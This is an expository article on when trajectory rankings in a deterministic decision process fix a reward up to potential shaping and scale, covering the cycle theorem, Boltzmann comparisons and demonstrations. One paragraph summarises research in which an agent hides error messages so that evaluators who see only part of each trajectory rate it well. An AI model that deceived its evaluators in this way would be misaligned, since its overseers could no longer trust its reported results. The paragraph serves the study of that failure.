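# When the transition graph of a deterministic decision process identifies its reward up to shaping and scale

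## Rewards, trajectories and the transition graph

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Normally, a designer assigns a reward to every action in every situation, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects a high total. The theory of reward identification starts instead with someone's ranking of every possible course of events in an environment, from worst to best. The ranking is assumed to come from adding up a reward that nobody wrote down, and the problem is to determine how much of that reward an outsider could recover.

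A person's comparisons between trajectories cannot fully determine the reward. Doubling every reward doubles each trajectory's total and leaves their order unchanged. Potential shaping moves reward from one step to another and leaves many of the comparisons unchanged. Whether these are the only remaining ambiguities depends on how the transition graph connects the states and on which trajectories the person compared.

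The question matters because people now often infer rewards instead of writing them. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) note that rewards for complicated tasks are difficult to design by hand. They can instead be learned from data, such as expert demonstrations or a person's preferences between behaviours, but several rewards often fit the data equally well, however much data there is. A familiar example is reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models, which *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes as using a learned reward model to assign one number to a completed response. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) use expert demonstrations alone to learn an explicit reward over a small set of features of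 each response, then use that reward to rerank outputs and train the model further.

Economists have worked on much the same problem for decades. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the example of a researcher who observes physicians' treatment decisions and wants to quantify how the physicians weigh risk against benefit.

Ambiguity in the inferred reward is often harmless. As Skalse and colleagues stress, nobody needs to choose between candidate rewards that all lead to the same outcome in the use at hand. Ambiguity does harm when someone treats the reward values as an explanation or uses them in a new setting. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) describe a financial institution that wants to predict how its customers will behave after the economic climate changes. It infers their incentives from past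 behaviour, assumes they have not changed, and works out the best behaviour in the new climate. The forecast may be wrong if the inferred reward only reproduces the old behaviour.

### A decision process drawn as a graph

A Markov decision process is a standard model of sequential choice, consisting of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for which state comes next, and a reward for each step. The next state can depend partly on chance, but in a deterministic process each action in each state leads to one known next state.

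The transition graph of a deterministic decision process has one vertex for each state and one arc for each state-action pair. Each arc runs from the state where the agent acts to the state where it lands. This construction also appears in *Fast Online Exact Solutions for Deterministic MDPs with Sparse Rewards* (2018). We write n for the number of states and m for the number of arcs. If two actions lead from one state to the same next state, the graph has two parallel arcs, each with its own reward. A reward function is then a list of m numbers, one per arc.

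A three-state graph from Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, is enough to show most of what can happen. From A the agent can go to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. So n is 3, m is 4, and the agent has a choice only at A. The paper uses the graph without particular rewards. To allow arithmetic, let the rewards be 1 for A to B, 2 for B to A, 4 for A to C and 0 for C to B.

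A trajectory is a finite or infinite walk along the arcs that may revisit states. A directed cycle is a finite trajectory of at least one step that ends in the state where it began, and its length is the number of steps. The three-state graph has two cycles that repeat no state except the first: A-B-A, of length 2, and A-C-B-A, of length 3. Every longer cycle, such as A-B-A-C-B-A of length 5, is made by joining copies of these two.

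A graph is strongly connected if every state can be reached from every other along directed arcs. The three-state graph is strongly connected because the loop A-C-B-A visits every state. (*Fast Online Exact Solutions for Deterministic MDPs with Sparse Rewards* calls this property "fully connected".) The graph for text generation is not strongly connected. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) treats a language model's output as a deterministic process in which the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the next state is the text with that token appended. Because the text only grows, the agent can never return to an earlier state, and the graph branches from the prompt like a tree.

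The period of a graph is the greatest common divisor of its cycle lengths, and a graph with period 1 is aperiodic. In a graph with a larger period, an agent's starting state and the number of steps it has taken rule out some states. The three-state example has cycles of lengths 2 and 3, so it is aperiodic, and an agent that leaves A can return in any number of steps from two upwards. Deleting the arc from A to B leaves only the cycle of length 3, so the period becomes 3 and an agent that starts at A can be there only at steps 0, 3, 6 and so on.

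Kim and colleagues instead use a vertex for each state-action pair, so the three-state example would have four vertices in their graph. This difference matters when comparing theorems across papers, though a cycle has the same length in both kinds of graph.

### Returns and rankings

The return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it, each weighted by a power of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If the trajectory visits states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ and collects rewards $r_0, \dots, r_{T-1}$, its return is

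$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}.$$

Without discounting (γ = 1), every reward counts in full whenever it arrives. With γ below 1, later rewards count for less, and an infinite trajectory on a finite graph always has a finite return. The loop A-C-B-A has a return of 4 + 0 + 2 = 6 at γ = 1 and 4 + 0 + 2/4 = 4.5 at γ = 1/2.

The cycle sum is the total undiscounted reward from going around a cycle once. It does not depend on the starting state. In the example, A-B-A has cycle sum 3 and A-C-B-A has cycle sum 6.

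A ranking orders a stated set of trajectories by return, including ties, but doesn't record the sizes of the differences. Without discounting, the two trajectories of two steps that begin at A are A-B-A, which returns 3, and A-C-B, which returns 4, so A-C-B ranks higher. The ranking would be the same if A-C-B returned 400. The set must be stated because comparing only trajectories that begin at A gives less information than comparing all trajectories with each other.

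Multiplying the reward by a positive factor multiplies every return by that factor, so no ranking of trajectories can determine the reward's scale.

A ranking still contains much more information than a description of the best behaviour. Without discounting, the loop A-C-B-A earns an average of 2 per step and A-B-A earns 1.5, so repeating the longer loop is best over the long run. This remains true if the reward for moving from A to C rises from 4 to 5. But under the original reward, one trip round A-C-B-A ties with two trips round A-B-A, at 6 each, and the new reward breaks that tie. The change is therefore visible in the full ranking but not in the optimal behaviour.

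### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) established potential shaping in reinforcement learning with *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They asked which extra rewards, added during training to guide a learner towards its goal, leave the optimal policy (the best rule for choosing actions) unchanged. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with an earlier form of the result, in 1975.

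The recipe begins with a potential, a function Φ that assigns a number to each state. Every arc from a state s to a state s′ then receives the additional reward

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Ng and colleagues proved that additions of this form always preserve the optimal policy. They also proved a converse, that any other addition may lead to a suboptimal policy unless one assumes more about the process. A known transition graph is such an assumption. The converse covers additions that must preserve the optimal policy whatever the transitions are, so it leaves open which other additions might go undetected on a particular graph.

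Along a trajectory the extra rewards nearly all cancel. Step t contributes, with its discount weight, $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$. The next step begins by subtracting $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$, which is precisely what step t added. The sum telescopes, and over T steps only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

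*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops the comparison with physics that the word "potential" suggests. The energy needed to carry a weight up a hill depends only on the heights of the bottom and the top, not on the path. Similarly, without discounting, the total shaping reward along a trajectory depends only on the potentials of its first and last states.

In the three-state example, set γ = 1 and choose Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(C) = −2.

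| Arc | Original reward | Shaping term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 2 |
| B to A | 2 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 |
| A to C | 4 | −2 − 0 = −2 | 2 |
| C to B | 0 | 1 − (−2) = 3 | 3 |

Every number has changed, and the two rewards seem to describe different tasks. The step from A to C earns the most under the original reward, while the step from C to B earns nothing there but the most under the new one. Yet A-B-A now sums to 2 + 1 = 3 and A-C-B-A to 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, the same totals as before. A cycle ends where it starts, so without discounting the two leftover terms cancel.

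An addition that does not come from a potential can change which behaviour is optimal. Suppose a designer wants to encourage the step from A to B and adds 2 to its reward. The cycle sum of A-B-A rises from 3 to 5. Before the change, an agent starting and ending at A could earn 12 in six steps by going round the longer loop twice, or 9 by going round the shorter one three times. With the bonus, the shorter loop earns 15 and becomes the better choice. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to additions that do not come from a potential.

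Because of the leftover terms, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ and $-\Phi(s_0)$, what a ranking can reveal depends heavily on where the trajectories start and end. In the example, still without discounting, A-B and A-C-B share a start and an end, so shaping adds the same amount to both. Their returns go from 1 and 4 to 2 and 5, and the order holds. A-B and A-C end in different states, and shaping changes their returns from 1 and 4 to 2 and 2. A lower potential at C would have put A-B ahead. Different starts can also change the order. B-A and C-B-A tie at 2 under the original reward, and shaping moves them to 1 and 4. Ranking trajectories with different starts or different ends can therefore reveal some of the shaping that would be missed by comparing only trajectories that share both.

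With discounting, the change in return also depends on the trajectory's length, because the end term is multiplied by $\gamma^T$. Suppose γ = 1/2, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 16. The one-step trajectory A-B gains 8 and the two-step trajectory A-C-B gains only 4, so returns of 1 and 4 become 9 and 8. Their order reverses even though both trajectories start at A and end at B. This problem doesn't arise for infinite trajectories with γ below 1, because the end term tends to zero and every trajectory from the same start shifts by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$. For trajectories that stop, Skalse and colleagues set the potential to zero in every terminal state, meaning a state that the agent can never leave and that gives zero reward.

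Length also matters when we add a per-step constant k to the reward of every arc. With γ below 1, this is a special case of shaping, because giving every state the potential −k/(1 − γ) adds exactly k to each arc's reward. Without discounting, a constant potential adds nothing, but the per-step constant adds k times the length to every cycle sum. Subtracting 4 from every arc in the three-state example changes the cycle sums from 3 and 6 to −5 and −6, so the longer loop now ranks below the shorter one instead of above it.

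## What comparisons of trajectories reveal about a reward

Potential shaping and the per-step constant are two changes to the reward that leave some comparisons of trajectories the same. To find every such change, it helps to write each trajectory as a list of m numbers, one per arc. Without discounting, each number is how many times the trajectory uses that arc, and the return is the sum of each count times its arc's reward. With discounting, each use at step t counts as $\gamma^t$ instead of 1. At γ = 1/2, the loop A-C-B-A has entries 1 for A to C, 1/2 for C to B and 1/4 for B to A.

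Subtracting one trajectory's list from another's gives their comparison vector. If c is the comparison vector of two trajectories and r is the reward, the difference between their returns is

$$c \cdot r = \sum_{\text{arcs } a} c_a r_a .$$

Now add a change D to the reward. The return difference moves by c · D, so it stays the same exactly when c · D = 0, which is to say when D is orthogonal to c. A change is invisible to a whole set of return differences when it is orthogonal to every comparison vector in the set. These invisible changes form a linear space of dimension

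$$m - \operatorname{rank},$$

where the rank is the largest number of comparison vectors of which none is a combination of the others. This is the remaining freedom for someone who knows the return differences. Scale is not part of it, because doubling the reward doubles every difference. The rank also cannot exceed m, so even an infinite list of trajectories contains at most m comparisons that add anything new.

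### Counting the freedom in the three-state example

Take the three-state example without discounting, and compare walks that start and end at A.

| Trajectory | A to B | B to A | A to C | C to B | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A-B-A-B-A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| A-C-B-A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Subtracting the first row from the second gives the comparison vector (1, 1, 0, 0), and subtracting the first row from the third gives (−1, 0, 1, 1). Every other walk from A back to A consists of copies of the two loops, so its list is a sum of copies of the loops' lists, and no further comparison raises the rank above 2. Since m = 4, the remaining freedom has dimension 4 − 2 = 2.

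Let D = (d₁, d₂, d₃, d₄) be a vector in that two-dimensional space. Since D is orthogonal to the two vectors, d₁ + d₂ = 0 and d₃ + d₄ = d₁. Setting d₁ = p and d₃ = q gives D = (p, −p, q, p − q), which is potential shaping with Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = p and Φ(C) = q. So these comparisons leave only shaping undetermined, as expected from the general cycle theorem for a strongly connected graph.

An outsider who knew only the return differences might therefore choose a reward of 0 for A to B, 3 for B to A, 0 for A to C and 3 for C to B. This reward has the correct cycle sums, 3 and 6, and differs from the true reward by shaping with p = −1 and q = −4.

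The result changes if the outsider may compare only walks of equal length. Comparing walks of length 5 or less reveals nothing about the reward. The two walks of length 5, for example, each contain one short loop and one long loop in a different order, and without discounting the order doesn't affect the total reward. At length 6 the agent can go round the short loop three times or the long loop twice, and the comparison vector is (0, 2, 2, 2) − (3, 3, 0, 0) = (−3, −1, 2, 2). Greater lengths yield only multiples of this vector, because the only way to swap loops without changing the length is to trade three short ones for two long ones. The rank is therefore 1, and the remaining freedom has dimension 3.

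The extra dimension is the per-step constant. The entries of (−3, −1, 2, 2) add up to zero, so adding the same number to every arc's reward does not change the difference between the two returns. Subtracting 4 from every reward, for instance, turns the returns of 9 and 12 into −15 and −12, which still differ by 3. But the same subtraction reverses the order of the two cycle sums, so someone who sees only equal-length comparisons cannot know whether one trip round the long loop is worth more than one round the short loop.

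The same linear system arises in network tomography. *Link Delay Estimation via Expander Graphs* (2011) treats the delay along each path through a network as the sum of unknown delays on its links. *Neural Network Tomography* (2020) notes that here too, path measurements often do not determine the values on individual links, because the system is not always invertible.

The rank also limits what a learner can achieve with finite data. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) bounds the error of a reward fitted to noisy comparisons of trajectories with the same start. The paper describes each step by a list of features. If each arc has its own feature, the summed feature differences in the bound are comparison vectors. The bound weights an error D by the average of (c · D)² over the pairs compared. More data shrinks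 the errors that affect those comparisons, but an error orthogonal to every comparison vector has weight zero, whatever its size. To make the reward identifiable, the paper also requires the parameters to sum to zero. In the equal-length example, this removes the per-step constant but leaves the two dimensions of shaping.

### Data that give return differences

The rank criterion assumes that the outsider knows how much returns differ. A noiseless ranking gives only the sign of each difference, and it is harder to tell whether enough signs can determine a reward up to scale.

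The simplest source of differences is a person who reports the numerical return of each trajectory. Skalse and colleagues consider infinite trajectories that begin in a given set of initial states, with γ below 1. They show that the reported returns determine the reward up to shaping with a potential that is zero in every initial state and arbitrary changes to the reward on arcs that the agent can never reach (their Theorem 3.7).

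Pairwise choices can supply almost as much, provided that the person makes mistakes in a particular way. Under the Boltzmann or logistic model, a person who compares trajectories with returns G₁ and G₂ picks the second with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (G_2 - G_1)}},$$

where β is a positive number that measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Close calls produce many errors and lopsided ones produce few. Solving for the returns gives the log-odds formula,

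$$G_2 - G_1 = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

In the three-state example, A-B-A returns 3 and A-C-B returns 4. With β = 1, the person picks A-C-B about 73% of the time, and the log of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, the true difference between the returns. If A-C-B returned 400, the person would almost never pick A-B-A. The frequency of errors therefore gives information about the size of the difference, which a noiseless ranking would hide.

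Skalse and colleagues use this formula to prove that Boltzmann comparisons of infinite trajectories from the initial states determine the reward up to shaping whose potential takes the same value k in all initial states, and up to arbitrary changes to unreachable arcs (Theorem 3.9). They first compare every trajectory with one fixed reference trajectory. The log-odds then give every return up to one unknown constant, the return of the reference.

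It remains to show that two rewards r and r′ whose returns differ by a constant k must differ by shaping. Take a state s that the agent can reach, and fix one route to it. The agent can continue from s in many ways, but the route contributes the same amount each time. The return from s onwards under r, minus the return from s onwards under r′, must therefore be the same number for every continuation. Call it Φ(s). If the next arc leads from s to s′, splitting off its reward gives Φ(s) = r − r′ + γΦ(s′), and hence

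$$r' = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In an initial state no route comes first, so Φ equals k there.

Allowing finite trajectories of every length removes even this freedom. A trajectory of zero steps has a return of zero, so the vector comparing it with a single step has a 1 for that step's arc and zeros elsewhere. There are m such vectors, one for each arc, so the rank is m, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that the comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. It is hard to see how a person could reliably compare one step with nothing happening.

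This all depends on the error model. Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of noise do not reveal the sizes of differences, and that the argument needs exact choice probabilities, which would take unlimited repetitions of each comparison to obtain. If β is unknown, the log-odds give only β times each difference, so the scale of the reward is lost again. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies several raters of unknown reliability and finds that their choices fix the reward only up to a rescaling and a constant. Some raters in that model may systematically prefer the worse option, so even the sign is ambiguous, because reversing the reward and every rater's trust score fits the choices equally well.

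A more serious doubt is whether people judge by return at all. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites experiments by Knox and colleagues in which differences in regret predicted people's choices between short segments of behaviour better than differences in summed reward. Regret measures how far a segment falls short of the best available behaviour. In a deterministic task that ends, without discounting, a segment from s₀ to s_T with return G has regret

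$$V(s_0) - G - V(s_T),$$

where V(s) is the best total still obtainable from s. For segments that share a start and an end, the two values of V cancel in the comparison and both models predict the same choice. They come apart when the ends differ. Shaping adds Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) to G and lowers V(s) by Φ(s), if the potential is zero where the task ends, so it leaves regret unchanged. A person who judges by regret therefore reveals nothing about shaping, even in comparisons where a person who judges by return would. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) likewise notes that identifiability depends partly on the assumed model of choice.

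The person must also see what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies evaluators who see only part of each trajectory and judge it by the average return they expect given what they saw. Each list of arc counts is then replaced by an average over the trajectories the evaluator considers possible, which can lower the rank. In one of the paper's examples, a software agent can install a program with or without a command that hides error messages. If the installation succeeds, the log looks the same either way, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average of the two outcomes' values. A reward that strongly favours hiding errors may therefore fit the data perfectly.

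Preferences over lotteries can reveal the relative sizes of differences in return even if the person makes no errors. A lottery selects a trajectory at random with known probabilities, and the person ranks lotteries by expected return. In the example, the three-step trajectories from A are A-B-A-B, A-C-B-A and A-B-A-C, with returns 4, 6 and 7. The person chooses between A-C-B-A for certain and a gamble between the other two. The person is indifferent when the gamble gives A-B-A-C with probability 2/3, because 4 + (2/3) × 3 = 6. That probability shows that the difference between 4 and 6 is two-thirds of the difference between 4 and 7.

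By the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem, preferences over lotteries of trajectories determine the returns up to a positive factor and an added constant, so they fix the ratios of return differences but not their absolute size. Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding result for rewards in their Theorem 3.12. For infinite discounted trajectories, these preferences determine the reward up to positive scaling, shaping with equal potential in all initial states, and changes to unreachable arcs. Boltzmann comparisons leave the same ambiguity, except that they also fix the scale.

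### Demonstrations in a deterministic environment

An observer can sometimes learn return differences by watching someone act, without asking for comparisons. This works for a maximum-entropy demonstrator, who maximises expected return plus a bonus for randomness in the choice of actions. Such a demonstrator usually takes good actions but takes every available action some of the time.

Kim and colleagues define the information to recover through trajectory equivalence. Two rewards are trajectory equivalent if the return under one minus the return under the other is the same for all trajectories of a given length from the same initial state. Equivalently, the difference between the rewards is orthogonal to the comparison vector of every pair of such trajectories. This definition is stricter than agreement on a ranking, although Kim and colleagues describe equivalent rewards as representing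 the same preferences over trajectories. For example, doubling a reward preserves the ranking but produces a trajectory-equivalent reward only if all trajectories with the same length and initial state tie.

Their Theorem 1 covers deterministic transitions, a single initial state and any finite length. Under these conditions, the behaviour of a maximum-entropy demonstrator determines the reward up to trajectory equivalence, because the demonstrator follows a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its return.

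A short calculation without discounting shows where the exponential comes from. Let $V_t(s)$ be the highest return plus randomness bonus that the demonstrator can expect from state s at step t. If an arc with reward r leads from s to s′, the demonstrator takes it with probability

$$\exp\bigl(r + V_{t+1}(s') - V_t(s)\bigr).$$

The exponent has the form of a shaped reward, with V as the potential. Multiplying these probabilities along a trajectory adds the exponents, and the values of V cancel except at the two ends. V is zero after the last step, so the trajectory's probability is $\exp(G - V_0(s_0))$. If two rewards produce the same probabilities, their returns differ by the same constant on every trajectory, which is the difference between their values of $V_0(s_0)$. Conversely, adding a constant to all the returns leaves the probabilities unchanged.

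The three trajectories of three steps from A have returns of 4, 6 and 7, which give probabilities of about 3.5%, 26% and 70.5%. The logarithm of the ratio between two of these probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding returns. But these differences leave more of the reward undetermined than a constant added to every step. Each of the three trajectories uses the arc from B to A exactly once, so raising that arc's reward from 2 to 20 would not change the demonstrator's behaviour.

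Kim and colleagues detect such gaps with a path matrix, which has one row of counts for each trajectory. They show that, with one initial state and no discounting, trajectory equivalence leaves only the per-step constant exactly when the rank of this matrix equals m, the number of state-action pairs. Comparison vectors need only rank m − 1 for the same conclusion. The two criteria agree because the entries in each row of the path matrix sum to the common trajectory length, while those in each comparison vector sum to zero, so the matrix's rank is always one higher. In the example, the matrix has rank 3, one less than m. Whether longer trajectories close such a gap depends on the graph, particularly its period.

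Demonstrations also cannot show how a trajectory from state A compares with one from state B, because a demonstrator chooses only among the trajectories available from the current starting state. A person who answers questions about pairs can compare any two trajectories. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) draws the same distinction for optimal demonstrators and for people who correct a robot's path from a given start.

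Theorem 1 fails when the environment is random. Kim and colleagues give a counterexample in which every action, in every state, leads to a uniformly random next state. One reward is a constant c in every state, and another is the same except in one special state, where it is c + 10. The demonstrator cannot influence how often it visits the special state, so under both rewards the best policy is to choose actions uniformly at random, which maximizes the randomness bonus. The rewards therefore produce identical behaviour, but they are not trajectory equivalent, because the second gives a higher return to trajectories that visit the special state.

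According to Kim and colleagues, many researchers had assumed that the exponential formula still holds in random environments if one multiplies it by the transition probabilities. In the counterexample, without discounting, that formula would make a trajectory about 22,000 times more likely for each extra visit to the special state, which no policy could achieve.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when transitions are random, the log-probability of the demonstrator's choices equals the return minus a constant and minus a sum of residuals. Each residual measures luck: it is the value of the state the agent reached minus the average value of the states it might have reached. In a deterministic environment the residuals are always zero, so the log-probability and the return differ only by a constant. In the counterexample, the residuals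 account for all the variation in return.

The demonstrator's choices are therefore also unaffected by another kind of change, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. It moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward fixed. Together with shaping, it turns one of the rewards in the counterexample into the other, at least for γ below 1. Shaping first moves the extra 10 from leaving the special state to entering it, where it becomes 10γ. Every action has the same chance of leading there, so redistribution can spread this bonus evenly over all outcomes. This leaves a constant bonus at every step, which shaping can remove when there is discounting. In a deterministic environment, each action has only one possible outcome, so redistribution cannot move reward between outcomes.

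## Cycles and strong connectivity

In the three-state example, someone who compared walks from A back to A could not detect potential shaping but could detect every other change to the reward. Those comparisons reveal the two cycle sums, because going round a loop twice instead of once adds exactly one cycle sum to the return. The cycle theorem extends this result to every strongly connected graph. Without discounting, two rewards r and r′ on such a graph have the same sum on every directed cycle if and only if some potential Φ satisfies

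$$r'(a) - r(a) = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\quad\text{for every arc } a \text{ from } s \text{ to } s'.$$

### Building the potential

One direction of the theorem holds because undiscounted shaping leaves every cycle sum unchanged. For the converse, suppose that r and r′ have equal cycle sums, and let D = r′ − r on each arc. Then D sums to zero around every directed cycle, and it remains to find a potential that produces D.

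Choose any state as the root and give it potential 0. For every other state s, pick a path P from the root to s and let Φ(s) be the sum of D along that path. This definition is only sound if every path to s gives the same sum. Take another path P′ from the root to s. Because the graph is strongly connected, there is also a return path Q from s to the root. P followed by Q is a cycle, and so is P′ followed by Q, so

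$$D(P) + D(Q) = 0 = D(P') + D(Q),$$

and therefore D(P) = D(P′). Now take any arc from s to s′. A path to s followed by this arc is a path to s′, so Φ(s′) = Φ(s) + D, which rearranges to D = Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Parab, Singh and Nagar (2026), in *On Spectra of T-Gain Digraphs*, give the same proof with products in place of sums.

The reward of 0 for A to B, 3 for B to A, 0 for A to C and 3 for C to B has the same cycle sums as the original reward of 1, 2, 4 and 0. The changes are −1, 1, −4 and 3. With A as the root, the direct path to B gives Φ(B) = −1, and the path through C also gives −4 + 3 = −1. The two paths must give the same value because adding the arc from B to A, where the change is 1, turns each path into a cycle whose total change is 0.

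Choosing a different root adds a constant to the potential, which has no effect on any arc. The potential is unique up to this constant. If two potentials produce the same D, their difference is equal at the two ends of every arc, so in a connected graph it is the same everywhere.

By the theorem, cycle sums also determine some features of the reward exactly. Shaping cannot change the reward of a self-loop (an arc from a state to itself), because Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0. It changes the rewards of two parallel arcs by the same amount, so it preserves the difference between them.

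If two rewards have equal sums on every simple cycle, meaning one that repeats no state except the first, they have equal sums on every cycle. When a cycle visits some other state twice, the stretch between the two visits is itself a cycle, and cutting it out leaves a shorter one. Gleiss, Leydold and Stadler (2003), in *Circuit Bases of Strongly Connected Digraphs*, use repeated cuts of this kind to break any cycle into simple cycles. A finite graph has only finitely many simple cycles, so there are only finitely many sums to check.

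### How many cycle sums are independent

A potential consists of n numbers, and adding a constant to all of them does nothing, so shaping accounts for n − 1 dimensions of change. By the cycle theorem, these are all the changes that cycle sums cannot detect. The rank formula for the remaining freedom then gives the number of independent cycle sums as

$$m - (n-1) = m - n + 1.$$

The three-state example has n = 3 and m = 4, so there are two dimensions of shaping and two independent cycle sums.

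A connected graph has m − n + 1 independent loops when loops may run against the direction of an arc. A strongly connected graph has just as many independent cycles that follow the direction of every arc, though this is less obvious. Loho, Maat and Skomra (2025) prove this directly in *Cycle Patterns and Mean Payoff Games*. They take any circulation, an assignment of numbers to arcs in which the total into each state equals the total out of it. Every arc in a strongly connected graph lies on a directed cycle, so they can add multiples of directed cycles until no number is negative. Whenever an arc with a positive number leads into a state, some positive arc leads out, so a walk along positive arcs eventually closes a cycle. Subtracting the smallest number on this cycle from all its arcs brings at least one more arc to zero. Repeating this step reduces every number to zero, so the original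 circulation is a combination of directed cycles.

Gleiss and colleagues credit the basic result to the graph theorist Claude Berge and add a polynomial-time method for choosing m − n + 1 independent directed cycles with the smallest possible total length. This would suit an outsider who needs to observe as few steps as possible. According to *Integral Bases and p-Twisted Digraphs* (Hartmann, Schneider and Schneider, 1995), it is well known that the cycles can be chosen so that every other directed cycle is a whole-number combination of them. The outsider can then work out any remaining cycle sum by adding and subtracting the measured ones.

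The same count gives a standard form for rewards. Jenner and colleagues show that every reward splits in exactly one way into a shaping term and a divergence-free reward. Without discounting, and with equal weight on all states and arcs, a divergence-free reward is a circulation. On the three-state graph it has the form x for A to B, y for A to C, y for C to B and x + y for B to A. The cycle sums require 2x + y = 3 and x + 3y = 6, so x = 0.6 and y = 1.8. The original reward and the alternative of 0, 3, 0 and 3 both reduce to this one, as does every other reward with cycle sums 3 and 6. Jenner and colleagues also prove that the divergence-free reward has the smallest sum of squares in its class, which here is 12.6, compared with 21 for the original reward.

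### Testing whether two rewards differ by shaping

Listing every simple cycle quickly becomes impractical. A graph of 10 states, each with one arc to every other state, has 90 arcs and 1,112,073 simple cycles. The proof of the theorem suggests a much shorter test. *Fine-Grained Complexity of Ambiguity Problems on Automata and Directed Graphs* (2025) gives this test as an algorithm for deciding whether all cycles in a strongly connected graph have weight zero.

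A search from a root along the arcs reaches every state, and the arcs that first reach each new state form a spanning tree with n − 1 arcs. We set Φ to 0 at the root and work outwards along the tree, adding D for each arc to the potential of the state it leaves to get the potential of the state it enters. The tree arcs then satisfy D = Φ(s′) − Φ(s), so we only need to check this equation on the remaining m − n + 1 arcs, or 81 arcs for the graph with 10 states. The rewards differ by shaping exactly when every check succeeds. The running time is proportional to n + m.

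Suppose the reward for moving from A to C rises from 4 to 5. With A as the root, the tree consists of the arcs from A to B and from A to C, which give Φ(B) = 0 and Φ(C) = 1. The arc from B to A passes because its reward has not changed and Φ(A) − Φ(B) = 0. The arc from C to B fails because shaping would have changed its reward by Φ(B) − Φ(C) = −1, but its reward has not changed.

A failed check always means that some cycle's sum has changed. Here the change totals 0 along A-B and 1 along A-C-B. Adding the arc from B to A turns both paths into cycles whose changes differ by 1, so at least one cycle's sum must have changed. In this case, the sum of A-C-B-A rises from 6 to 7.

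The tree can also be used to construct a reward from the cycle sums alone. Shaping can always make the rewards on the n − 1 tree arcs zero, and the cycle sums then determine the other m − n + 1 rewards. The reward of 0, 3, 0 and 3 was constructed this way, with zeros on the arcs from A to B and from A to C.

If the two rewards may also differ in scale, we pick a cycle on which r does not sum to zero and divide the sum of r′ on that cycle by the sum of r. If this ratio λ is positive, we run the test on r′ − λr. If λ is zero or negative, the rewards do not match.

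### Long-run averages

Some ways of judging behaviour, such as long-run average reward, depend only on cycles. The long-run average reward of an infinite trajectory is the limit, as T goes to infinity, of its undiscounted total reward over the first T steps divided by T. If a trajectory eventually repeats one cycle forever, its average is the cycle sum divided by the cycle's length, and rewards before the cycle have no effect.

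Loho and colleagues study mean payoff games, a setting of this kind in which two opponents take turns choosing arcs and the long-run average reward decides the winner. Only the sign of each cycle sum matters for winning, and the signs contain far less information than the sums. A general bound in the paper implies that integer rewards from -4 to 4 on the three-state graph can produce every sign pattern that any reward can produce.

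Suppose instead that an outsider knows only the differences between cycles' average rewards. Adding a constant k to the reward on every arc raises every average by k, so it doesn't change these differences. Conversely, if a change D preserves all the differences, it raises every cycle's average by the same amount k. Subtracting k from D on every arc then leaves a change that sums to zero around every cycle, and in a strongly connected graph such a change must be shaping. The remaining freedom therefore has n dimensions, n − 1 from shaping and one from the per-step constant.

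In the three-state example, this leaves three dimensions out of four, the same as for walks of equal length. The averages are 1.5 and 2, so the outsider learns one number, their difference of 0.5. Subtracting 4 from the reward on every arc changes the averages to −2.5 and −2, which keeps their order and difference.

If the outsider sees only a ranking of the averages, the scale of the reward is lost too.

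### Arcs that lie on no cycle

Any graph splits into strongly connected components, which are the largest groups of states that can all reach one another. A state that cannot return to itself through any other state forms a component of its own. An arc between two components lies on no directed cycle, because a cycle would put both of its ends in the same component. An agent can use such an arc at most once, so its reward does not affect any long-run average.

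*When all directed cycles have the same weight* (2026) notes that a graph is strongly connected exactly when every arc lies on a directed cycle and the graph is connected if directions are ignored. So a connected graph that is not strongly connected has at least one arc that lies on no directed cycle, and the cycle sums give no information about that arc.

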